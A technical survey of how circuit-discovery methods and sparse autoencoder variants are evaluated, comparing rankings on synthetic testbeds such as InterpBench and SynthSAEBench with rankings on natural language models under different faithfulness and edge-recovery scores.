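Gupta and colleagues trained their models until they passed 100% of the intervention tests, and suggest that this could be why the models' gradients are very small. They also suggest that the small gradients could explain why EAP and Subnetwork Probing did worse than ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. If so, the ranking would reflect how they built the testbed, and would be weak evidence about how the methods rank on natural models.

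AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Gradient shrinkage can therefore lower EAP's AUROC only if it is uneven.

The choice of loss could cause this. ACDC and Subnetwork Probing used the KL divergence from the full model on the classification tasks. EAP can't use it, because the unmodified model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. Gupta and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy loss for EAP, −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer. With two possible answers whose scores differ by Δ, the derivative of this loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − p). Each prompt's edge scores therefore equal those computed from Δ itself, multiplied by −(1 − p).

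The factor doesn't change the order of the edges on any single prompt, at least if they are ranked by absolute size, but it matters when EAP averages over prompts. A prompt with p = 0.9 gets 100 times the weight of one with p = 0.999, so a handful of prompts on which the model is least sure can dominate the average. A very confident model could plausibly spoil EAP's ranking this way. But a model can reach 100% accuracy by giving the right answer only a modest lead, so perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee small gradients.

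The explanation is slightly different for the two numerical tasks, where EAP used the mean absolute error. The gradient of this error with respect to the output always has the same size, but its sign depends on whether the output is too high or too low. In a nearly perfect model, the tiny errors may go either way, so an edge's scores could cancel out across prompts. EAP did worse than edge-level Subnetwork Probing on all 16 tasks, including these two.

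EAP-IG also uses gradients, and it matched ACDC on the same models. The gradients must therefore contain useful information somewhere along the path between the prompts, and the problem must be near the clean prompt. There the model already has the right answer, so small changes hardly affect its output, as in the flat region of the min(1, a + b) example.

The explanation works less well for Subnetwork Probing. Its gradients come from a partly ablated network whose output has already moved away from the right answer, so they may not be small even if the intact model's gradients are. The edge-level version also depends on gradients, and it did nearly as well as ACDC. The conversion from nodes to edges is a simpler explanation for the node-level version's lower scores.

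The small-gradient explanation is therefore plausible for EAP, if it refers to gradients at the clean prompt, but doubtful for Subnetwork Probing. Running EAP on the same 16 models with Δ in place of the loss would test it directly. If EAP's AUROC rose to the level of EAP-IG's, most of its failure would come from the loss. If it stayed low, the small gradients would have to originate inside the network, and the next test would be whether EAP improves on models trained to a lower intervention accuracy.

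### A second semi-synthetic model with a different order

Mueller and colleagues' semi-synthetic model, which closely followed the InterpBench recipe, provides a partial test of this kind. On this model, every version of EAP and EAP-IG beats exact edge patching by a wide margin. If the training recipe made gradients useless at the clean prompt, plain EAP should have failed here too. Mueller and colleagues measured performance by the difference between two answers' scores (the Δ above), so EAP's better result fits the idea that the loss was responsible. The result doesn't prove this, because the task and training details also differ.

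InterpBench suggests that real interventions work better than gradient estimates, but results on Mueller and colleagues' model suggest the opposite. The two studies used different intervention methods, however. InterpBench used ACDC, which tests each edge with all previously removed edges still corrupted. Mueller and colleagues used exact edge patching, which tests each edge with the rest of the network intact. The min(1, a + b) example shows that these methods can give different answers, so exact patching's low score doesn't show how ACDC would have done on Mueller and colleagues' model.

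Both studies test EAP and EAP-IG, and their results partly agree. Gupta and colleagues found that EAP-IG performed far better than EAP, and an EAP score was higher than an EAP-IG score only 11% of the time. On Mueller and colleagues' model, the version of EAP-IG that moves activations also performed better than EAP, but the version that moves input embeddings did not.

The two studies also differ in what counts as a true edge. In InterpBench's 16 main models, each attention head of the Tracr program corresponds to one head of the trained model. In its separate model for indirect object identification, each step of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer of four heads. If Mueller and colleagues kept that mapping, their ground truth includes all four heads even where only one performs the step. A method that correctly gives an unused head a score of zero would then be penalized.

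InterpBench's 16 models are a better basis for ranking methods than a single model. But they share a training recipe and a source of circuits, so comparing them can't show how much the ranking depends on either.

### InterpBench's realism check

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether circuit discovery gives similar results on semi-synthetic and natural models. For each task, they trained a semi-synthetic model and an ordinary supervised model with the same architecture as the Tracr model. They ran ACDC on all three at a range of thresholds, replaced every component ACDC rejected with its mean activation, and recorded the resulting accuracy. They then correlated the accuracies between models.

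Averaged over five tasks, the correlation between the semi-synthetic models' accuracies and those of the ordinary models was 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models. The semi-synthetic models' weights were also distributed more like those of the ordinary models. On the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, the KL divergence between the weight distributions of the semi-synthetic and ordinary models was 0.16, compared with 6.87 between those of the Tracr and ordinary models.

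This is good evidence that semi-synthetic models are more realistic than compiled ones, at least as subjects for ACDC. It is not evidence that rankings transfer, because the check used only one method. ACDC could behave the same way on both kinds of model while EAP did much worse on one, and the small gradients are a reason to suspect this. Running all five methods on the ordinary models would have been more informative. These models have no known circuit, but one could still compare how much accuracy survives under each method and see whether the methods rank in the same order.

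The "natural" models in this check are also tiny networks that each learned one algorithmic task, so the check gives little evidence about language models. Gupta and colleagues make a more direct comparison. They measure how often the model's answer is wrong after they swap one component's activation for its value on another input. In their semi-synthetic model for indirect object identification, swapping a component in the circuit gives a wrong answer a median of 99% of the time, and swapping one outside it almost never does. In GPT-2 small, swapping a head in the hand-found circuit gives a wrong answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for heads outside it. Some heads outside the circuit have a larger effect than some inside it.

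Testing components individually finds the circuit far more easily in the semi-synthetic model. Effects there are near 0 or 1, so almost any threshold separates the circuit from the rest, whereas in GPT-2 small a little noise in a component's score can change its rank. ACDC's strong performance on InterpBench may depend partly on this clean separation.

In the same check, models trained with the earlier method, which had no strictness penalty, correlated better with the ordinary models (0.86 against 0.80) and had slightly more similar weights. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim. If the difference is real, the penalty that makes the ground truth trustworthy could also make the models a little less natural. That would make sense, because ordinary training doesn't stop unused components from taking part in a computation.

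### Newer methods on natural models

Papers on several newer methods claim to beat ACDC or EAP, mostly on the basis of natural models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) train a small SAE on the outputs of attention heads, using ten prompts, some clean and some corrupted. For each head and prompt, they record the most active latent. A head gets a high score if, on clean prompts, it often activates latents that it never activates on corrupted ones. The procedure involves no ablation and typically takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. On the three hand-found circuits, it had a higher AUROC than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP, except that ACDC did better on the edges of the docstring circuit. It also found the heads that push against the right name in indirect object identification, which ACDC tends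 to miss.

Hsu and colleagues' CD-T splits an activation into a relevant part β, usually its deviation from the average, and a remainder γ. It tracks both parts through each layer using fixed rules, without ablation or gradients. For example, a linear layer with weights W turns β into Wβ plus a share of the bias. The size of β at a later component shows how much the original component contributed. Hsu and colleagues also report that CD-T circuits need fewer nodes than ACDC or EAP circuits to match the full model's behaviour, so CD-T's advantage on these tasks doesn't depend only on agreement with manually identified circuits.

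*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores model components without using corrupted prompts. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, then finds directions that the gradients share. A head or MLP scores highly if it accounts for much of those shared directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or beat the EAP family. The comparison measured how quickly performance changes as one corrupts the top-ranked components, which tests whether the model needs them. A lead on this measure need not carry over to faithfulness, which tests whether the components are enough on their own.

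These results show that the methods do well on a few well-studied tasks in small language models. They can't show whether testbed results would have predicted this performance. Two of the three comparisons also rely on the same circuits found by hand, so any errors in those circuits affect both comparisons.

Results can change on harder tasks, even among natural models. Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On the astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the network, before its circuits were more faithful than randomly selected edges. Adding more integration steps did not help. Wu and Barez blame gradient noise, which averages out over a large dataset but not on one question, and EAP-IG's separate scoring of edges whose effects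 combine. Small circuits did exist. By drawing on paraphrases of a question, Wu and Barez found circuits with 1.3% of the edges that recovered about 60% of the model's performance on MMLU questions.

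## Checking whether the score changed the ranking

When researchers score a testbed by edge recovery and a natural model by faithfulness, scoring the testbed by faithfulness as well shows whether the change of score caused a reversal. Suppose methods A and B get these results, where higher is better:

| Method | Testbed, edge AUROC | Testbed, faithfulness | Natural model, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
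| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

On the testbed, A beats B on edge recovery but loses to B on faithfulness. Switching scores therefore caused the reversal. If A had also beaten B on faithfulness on the testbed, the change of model would have caused it.

Researchers can also keep a natural model and vary the score, using a circuit found by hand as the answer key. This takes fewer resources, but any mistakes in that circuit count against the methods.

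Either comparison requires the rest of the measurement to stay fixed, and researchers use "faithfulness" for many different measurements. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in an ablation, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and which token positions to ablate. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

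### The correct circuit depends on the ablation

The choice of ablation can even change which edges belong in the correct circuit of a compiled model. Miller and colleagues show this with the Tracr program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. Its attention head uses one edge from the input only for token positions. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, but not when the replacement value comes from another prompt, because the positions are the same in both prompts.

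For this program and the one that reverses a list, Conmy and colleagues' answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, but their main comparison replaced activations with those from other prompts instead of zeros. When Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match that comparison, ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP all recovered both circuits perfectly.

The original differences between the algorithms on these programs are therefore weak evidence of which one is best. Miller and colleagues also made Subnetwork Probing and HISP score edges instead of nodes, which probably explains part of why those two methods improved. ACDC already worked on edges, so the answer key is the likely reason it improved. Every method reaches the maximum score on both programs, so they are too easy to use for ranking the methods.

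In natural models, a circuit's score depends on the choice of ablation. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. They ablated whole nodes with mean activations and treated each token position separately. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of means lowered the score, as did ablating every token position, and some combinations gave scores below zero. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts also gives a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average preference by the full model's.

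Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation also removes whatever makes the model predict a name next, so a faithful circuit has to include that mechanism. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that mechanism in place and tests only how the model chooses between the names. Neither choice is wrong, but methods may rank differently under each. A fair comparison uses the same ablation to find the circuits, define the answer key and evaluate the results.

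### Overlap with a known circuit against faithfulness

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, kept the model fixed and varied how they evaluated the circuits. They ran EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and used each method's edge scores to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where necessary. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and more faithful on many. Node overlap hardly distinguished the two methods, because both methods' circuits contained most of the nodes in the reference circuits.

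The two scores can differ greatly. One EAP circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes in the circuit found by hand for indirect object identification, but its faithfulness was 0%. A similar circuit for the greater-than task had a faithfulness of 51%.

A likely reason is that node overlap ignores the edges between nodes. A circuit can include every important head and still lack the edge that carries the name to the output. The missing edge would lower the edge recovery score, but only slightly. If a circuit has 100 true edges and a method ranks 99 of them at the top and one at the bottom, its AUROC is still 0.99. But if all the information passes through that one edge, leaving it out can reduce faithfulness to zero. Edge recovery gives every true edge the same weight, whereas faithfulness depends on the effect of leaving edges out. A method that makes many harmless mistakes can therefore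 score worse than another on edge recovery and better on faithfulness.

The comparison of ACDC with gradient methods may depend on the score. ACDC had no advantage when Hsu and colleagues scored methods by the attention heads they recovered. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored circuits by the accuracy they preserved on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2–15%.

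This result has several possible causes besides the score. Makou and colleagues chose circuit sizes that suited ACDC, but EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to keep at least half of the accuracy. They also built circuits from the highest-scoring edges, which can leave pieces that don't connect to the output. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search instead because it gave more faithful circuits. So the ranking of two discovery methods can depend on how researchers turn edge scores into a circuit, even when the model and the faithfulness score stay the same.

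### Two faithfulness scores, two orders

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has two faithfulness scores. Let f(C_k) be the faithfulness of a method's circuit when it may keep a proportion k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

A higher CPR is better. CMD is the faithfulness distance used in the earlier worked example, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both integrals from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. Because they integrate over k itself, the three largest sizes (20%, 50% and 100%) carry 85% of the weight. Circuits with at most 5% of the edges carry only about 7% of the weight, although these are the circuits a person could hope to understand. Two methods that differ only in their small circuits will therefore get almost the same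 CPR and CMD.

If f never exceeds 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR, and the two scores rank methods identically. They can disagree only when some circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which happens when a circuit leaves out components that push against that answer. If E is the area by which the faithfulness curve rises above 1, then

CMD = 1 − CPR + 2E.

A method that exaggerates the model's behaviour scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. A method that reproduced the model perfectly at every circuit size would have a CMD of 0 but a CPR of only 1, so it would lose to the exaggerating method on CPR. For example, on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, UGS and the version of EAP-IG that moves input embeddings tie on CMD at 0.03, but their CPRs are 0.97 and 1.85.

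EAP-IG's CPR and CMD figures must describe different circuits, because a CPR of 1.85 implies a CMD of at least 0.85. Mueller and colleagues build a separate set of circuits for each metric, choosing edges with the highest positive scores for CPR and edges with the largest absolute scores for CMD. A method may therefore rank differently on the two metrics because of how edges are selected as well as how the metrics are calculated.

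Such a disagreement occurred in the 2025 shared task, where three teams entered eight circuit-discovery methods. One team's hybrid entry, which averages the edge scores of four existing methods, had the strongest CPR overall. Nikankin and colleagues instead improved how edges are selected. They explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) that choosing edges by absolute score can include too many negative edges, which makes CMD worse. Their method resamples the data to discard edges whose scores change sign, reserves a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges, and chooses edges by integer linear programming (ILP), which optimizes the whole selection at once.

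Nikankin and colleagues' entry was especially strong on CMD in most settings, but not for Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about object colours. The table shows the five methods for which Arad and colleagues report both scores in this setting, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.09 (1) | 1.00 (3) |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.13 (2) | 0.79 (4) |
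| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.14 (3) | 1.05 (2) |
| EAP, mean | 0.16 (4) | 0.13 (5) |
| Nikankin and colleagues' ILP entry | 0.45 (5) | 1.22 (1) |

The ILP entry comes last on CMD and first on CPR, and the rank correlation between the columns is −0.3. The test set for this task has only 50 questions, so the order of the middle three entries on CMD and the ILP entry's lead on CPR may well be noise. Its last place on CMD seems less likely to be noise, because its distance is almost three times the next worst. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" in the competition and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

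CMD is more suitable than CPR for comparison with edge recovery. A testbed's answer key lists every edge that takes part in the computation, including any that make the right answer less likely, and CPR rewards methods for leaving those edges out.

### Scoring both kinds of model by faithfulness

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, applied the same faithfulness score to circuits in ten InterpBench models and in natural models on four tasks. They started with the reference circuit for each task, rather than with discovery methods, and swapped some of its parts for parts outside it to produce many alternative circuits of the same size. They then compared pairs of circuits on faithfulness, based on the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, and on agreement, the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's.

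When both measures used activations from other prompts, the more faithful of two alternative circuits had the lower agreement in 4–8% of pairs on the natural tasks and 1–16% on InterpBench. Switching the faithfulness score to zero ablation raised the share to 53% on the greater-than task and about 70% on two InterpBench models. The choice of ablation made a bigger difference than the kind of model did.

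On InterpBench, Geng and colleagues could also check whether the known circuit scored higher than the alternatives. When they ablated with activations from other prompts, an alternative with lower agreement had the higher faithfulness in at most 9% of comparisons on any model. With zero ablation, this happened in 77% of comparisons on one model. If the true circuit scores poorly, a method that finds it will rank too low, so anyone who scores a testbed by faithfulness should first confirm that the true circuit scores well.

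Agreement also comes from an ablated model, so it isn't an independent standard of correctness. Some of the mismatches must reflect the small samples, or the difference between matching a whole probability distribution and matching the top answer. Many of the mismatches under ordinary resampling are tiny, but 1,138 of the InterpBench pairs differ in agreement by at least 5 percentage points. Geng and colleagues also tested circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level Subnetwork Probing on the natural tasks, where the mismatch rate was 13–24%. But they compared circuits from the same method, so these rates don't show how often two methods would swap ranks.

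Their study also found that an edge-based evaluation on InterpBench can cut off signals the true circuit relies on if it keeps only the listed edges, because InterpBench's own evaluation keeps whole nodes. Geng and colleagues avoided this by keeping every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit. But if a method chose the circuit edge by edge, keeping every outgoing edge restores edges that the method removed. Makou and colleagues found that this brought back many edges ACDC had removed, which raised the accuracy of one set of edges in the largest Pythia model by 85 percentage points.

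### Why several circuits can be equally faithful

Even a perfect faithfulness score would not always agree with edge recovery, because a model can have more than one faithful circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* using three kinds of connection. In an AND gate, a component has an effect only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, as in the min(1, a + b) example. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

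A smallest fully faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one edge from each OR gate, and it doesn't matter which. Suppose a true circuit has 20 edges, ten of which form five OR gates with two inputs each. Then there are 2⁵ = 32 smallest circuits, each with 15 edges. Two that make opposite choices at every gate share only 10 of their 20 distinct edges, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5. A method that returns one of these circuits and gives every other edge a score of zero has an edge AUROC of 0.875 rather than 1, because it leaves out five edges that faithfulness doesn't require.

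Chen and colleagues show that the usual procedure, which starts from a clean run and corrupts edges, can't find complete OR gates. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring clean activations finds complete OR gates but misses parts of AND gates, so they combine the two procedures to recover all three kinds of gate. This suggests a stricter score, *completeness*, which measures how much of the behaviour disappears after removing the circuit from the model. A circuit with only one edge of an OR gate fails this test because the other edge remains in the model and keeps the gate working.

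Makou and colleagues looked for the same effect in natural models. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence of random words and then part of it again, and must supply the next word. They ran ACDC three times for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control. Across the five models, this gave 75 circuits.

Circuits for different frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.37 in the largest model. But circuits from repeated runs on the *same* band overlapped only slightly more (0.39), and in some cases only 21% of the edges appeared in all three runs. Even so, a circuit from one run was as accurate on another run's test data as on its own, to within 2%. Edges that ACDC had selected for only one band gave 81–97% as much benefit on the other bands as on that band.

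Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out one computation. Their tests could detect a real difference, because the same procedure found circuits that differed in both function and structure in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. The circuits in the Pythia models also had much in common. In all but the smallest model, edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The remaining edges account for most of the variation between runs.

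But different circuits don't always carry out the same computation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits for one version of a task on another version, such as a different sentence template. Both circuits remained faithful when swapped in only 43 of 136 pairs. Low overlap alone can't show whether a method has found a different mechanism or an equivalent set of edges, and testing each circuit on the other's data gives better evidence.

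It is unclear how common equivalent circuits are. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for one task if the model favours its answer by some margin, but it doesn't show how often they occur. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and finds that alternative circuits are common when the model has low confidence in its answer, but rarer when its confidence is high.

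### Whether edge recovery is still a fair standard

If several circuits are equally faithful, scoring edge recovery against only one of them penalizes methods that find another. The penalty is uneven because some methods tend to keep one edge of an OR gate and others find both, as in the min(1, a + b) example. This is a serious problem for hand-found circuits in natural models, where nobody knows how many alternatives exist.

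One argument for testbeds is that they have a single known correct answer. A method that selects a component outside the circuit in a Tracr or InterpBench model has probably made a mistake, whereas in GPT-2 it might have found a backup component. Edge AUROC also has a known maximum, but Mueller and colleagues point out that the best possible CPR or CMD for a natural model can't be known in advance.

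This reply is correct but incomplete, because the answer is fixed only for a particular ablation, as the two Tracr programs show. Testbeds are also easier because they lack backup components, and this affects the ranking. A method that handles redundancy badly isn't penalised on a model without redundancy, but it could do poorly on a language model if the user needs to find every component involved, for instance to remove a behaviour.

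One remedy is to mark interchangeable edges in the answer key and, when the goal is a small faithful circuit, give full credit for any one of them. The key should require all of them if the goal is to find every part of the mechanism, and the corresponding score on a natural model is completeness. This is feasible for small compiled models because a researcher can test every combination of edges. Building backups into some of these models would also show which methods handle redundancy before they are tried on a language model.

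## Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data and on language models

Researchers can score a sparse autoencoder (SAE) method on synthetic activations with known features, or on a language model, where the true features are unknown. Some rankings of SAE variants agree across the two settings and some reverse. In one case, two teams using the same testbed ranked SAE variants in conflicting orders.

### How the variants differ

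Most SAEs compute their latents f from an activation vector a in a single pass and then rebuild the vector as â. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux,

where S is a penalty on using too many latents and L_aux is an auxiliary term that revives latents that have stopped firing ("dead" latents). The variants differ mainly in the penalty S and in the encoder's function σ, which determines which latents are active:

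- L1 SAEs use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and penalise the sum of the latents' activations.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents for each input and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a whole batch, so k is only an average and some inputs can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents.
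- Matryoshka SAEs order their latents and add up the loss for several nested groups, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on. Each group has to rebuild the input alone, which pushes common, general concepts into the early latents.

Matching Pursuit SAEs replace the single pass with a loop. Let r be the residual, the part of the input not yet explained, which starts as the whole vector a. At each step the SAE picks the latent whose direction w has the largest dot product with r, records w·r as its activation, and subtracts that component:

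r ← r − (w·r)w.

After k steps it stops. It has no separate encoder weights, since the same directions serve to choose latents and to rebuild the input.

### What SynthSAEBench contains and measures

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with random unit vectors as feature directions and adjust them to reduce their overlap. The average feature still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2 2B would be about as crowded.

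Each activation vector starts as a set of random numbers, one per feature, that are correlated with each other. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, set so that the most common features fire on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on about 0.05%. A hierarchy then restricts which features can fire together. In this hierarchy, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The activation vector is the sum of the firing features' directions, each multiplied by a random strength. On average, about 34 features fire per sample.

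The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably always too narrow as well. Two scores measure how well it recovers the features. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosines:

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|,

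where L is the number of latents, N is the number of features, and the sum runs over the pairs. The other score treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall R is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R), averaged over latents.

MCC compares the directions of latents and features, while F1 compares when they fire, so a latent can do well on one and badly on the other. F1 also allows several latents to be paired with the same feature. Ten latents that copy one easy feature could all score well, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report how many latents track different features. Neither MCC nor F1 penalises a narrow SAE for the 12,288 features it has too few latents to represent.

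### The claimed agreement with language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best but scored badly on both recovery measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly throughout. All three findings match earlier results on language models, including the rankings on SAEBench, a suite of practical tests.

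Supervised probes also beat SAEs in both settings. On synthetic data, logistic-regression probes reached an F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision in both settings, but this match is weak evidence because almost any detector behaves this way when it fires more often.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to real SAEs. However, a large part of the case for the testbed's realism is that it reproduces language-model rankings, which they knew before they published it. Even if they had fixed every setting in advance, random rankings of five architectures would have the correct leader for both recovery and reconstruction about once in 25 tries, and knowing the rankings beforehand makes the match even less surprising.

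The agreement doesn't seem to come from careful tuning of the testbed's settings, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the correlations, how often features fire and the depth of the hierarchy, and the same two architectures still ranked highest, with one exception discussed below. This is good evidence that the testbed captures something about these particular architectures. To show that it can predict rankings on language models, researchers would need to rank a new method on the testbed first and on language models afterwards.

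One such attempt exists, and its result is unclear. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) describes how an AI agent raised F1 on the testbed from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes was an encoder that refines its initial estimate over a few steps. On language models, this encoder seemed to break at one step size, and at smaller step sizes Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise. Properly evaluating one architectural change on language models can cost more than $1,000 in computing. This expense is a reason to want a testbed, but it is also why nobody has settled whether this one predicts anything new.

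### Matching Pursuit wins on one testbed and loses on another

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced the Matching Pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, where it did very well on synthetic data. They designed it for hierarchies with *conditional orthogonality*, in which concepts at different levels have perpendicular directions but concepts on the same level may overlap. The algorithm suits this structure because each subtraction leaves a residual exactly perpendicular to the direction just removed. After subtracting the "animal" direction, it fits what is left, such as "dog".

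The test data had 20 concepts, with 11 parents and nine children split evenly among three of those parents. L1 and BatchTopK SAEs showed *feature absorption*, in which a child's latent includes part of the parent's direction and the parent's latent no longer fires when the child is present. Matryoshka SAEs avoided this but distorted the relations between siblings. Only Matching Pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the relations within each level when overlap within levels was low to moderate. Its accuracy on both fell when overlap was high.

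In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) then tried the method on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, using SAEs with about 32,000 latents and L0 values of roughly 85 and 265. Matching Pursuit again gave the best reconstruction and Matryoshka the worst. But when Chanin used a single latent, or the best 16, to classify text on more than 140 datasets, every Matching Pursuit SAE did worse than both BatchTopK and Matryoshka at both sparsity levels. Matching Pursuit also had much more feature absorption, which it was supposed to avoid. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and doesn't claim that the analysis is rigorous.

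These two studies used different scores as well as different data, so they can't show on their own what caused the reversal. SynthSAEBench's MCC compares learned directions with true ones, as Costa and colleagues did, and Matching Pursuit still does poorly on it. The change of score therefore can't be the whole explanation. The absence of a hierarchy can't be either, because SynthSAEBench has one, and in 768 dimensions most of its parents and children are nearly perpendicular.

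The more likely cause is the number of features relative to the number of dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features and the L0 of 25 fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap grew, the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better even though its MCC and F1 fell.

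Matching Pursuit can reduce reconstruction error by activating latents whose features are absent. For a rough estimate, suppose the residual contains no feature that the latents represent. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest will have a cosine of about 0.13 with the residual by chance, and subtracting that component removes about 1.7% of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.23 and the reduction about 5%. Matching Pursuit searches for the closest direction at every step, so it can exploit these chance matches repeatedly. An ordinary encoder computes all its activations at once, without access to the residual left by the other latents, so it has less opportunity to do this. Training then adjusts the directions to make the chance matches more useful.

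Absorption can help in a similar way. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors for "animal" and "dog", so that a dog gives the activation p + c. With p and c as its latents, Matching Pursuit needs two steps to reconstruct this activation. If the dog latent is instead (p + c)/√2, its dot product with the activation is √2, larger than p's dot product of 1. Matching Pursuit picks it first and finishes in one step, which leaves a step free for something else. The animal latent then stays inactive on dogs. An ordinary SAE can absorb features too, but its encoder has to learn to turn the animal latent off. In Matching Pursuit this happens automatically, because nothing in the animal direction remains after the first step.

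On a small tree, the algorithm may have had enough steps to cover every active concept, so saving a step would not have helped. SynthSAEBench has 34 active features on average, and the SAEs in this experiment could use only 25 latents, so a saved step was always useful. This is a guess about the data of Costa and colleagues, but they could check it by reducing the number of steps until the algorithm no longer covers the active concepts.

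It is also uncertain whether the same mechanism operates in Gemma, because nobody can change the amount of overlap in a trained language model. Chanin's later experiment provides some indirect support, since the agent's refined encoder also explained more of the variance but followed the true features less well when it used more than about three refinement steps. Both cases suggest that a more powerful encoder needs to be judged on something other than reconstruction.

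Costa and colleagues said they aimed to show what an encoder matched to hierarchical structure could find, and they warned that the method might suit "flat or entangled regimes" poorly. They did not present it as a better SAE in general, so it would be a mistake to read the result on 20 concepts as a ranking for language models.

### Two teams and one testbed

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also ran SynthSAEBench in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and their ranking looks very different from the original one. They measured recovery by *mean maximum cosine similarity* (MMCS), which is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, averaged over all true features.

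| SAE | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The two studies conflict on the three architectures that both teams tested, with Matryoshka ranking first among these in one study and last in the other. TopK's large lead doesn't contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, because their comparison did not include TopK.

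Sparsity can't explain this. Matryoshka ranks last at k = 100, which is about three times the true number of active features, but it also ranks last at k = 20, which is within the range Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested.

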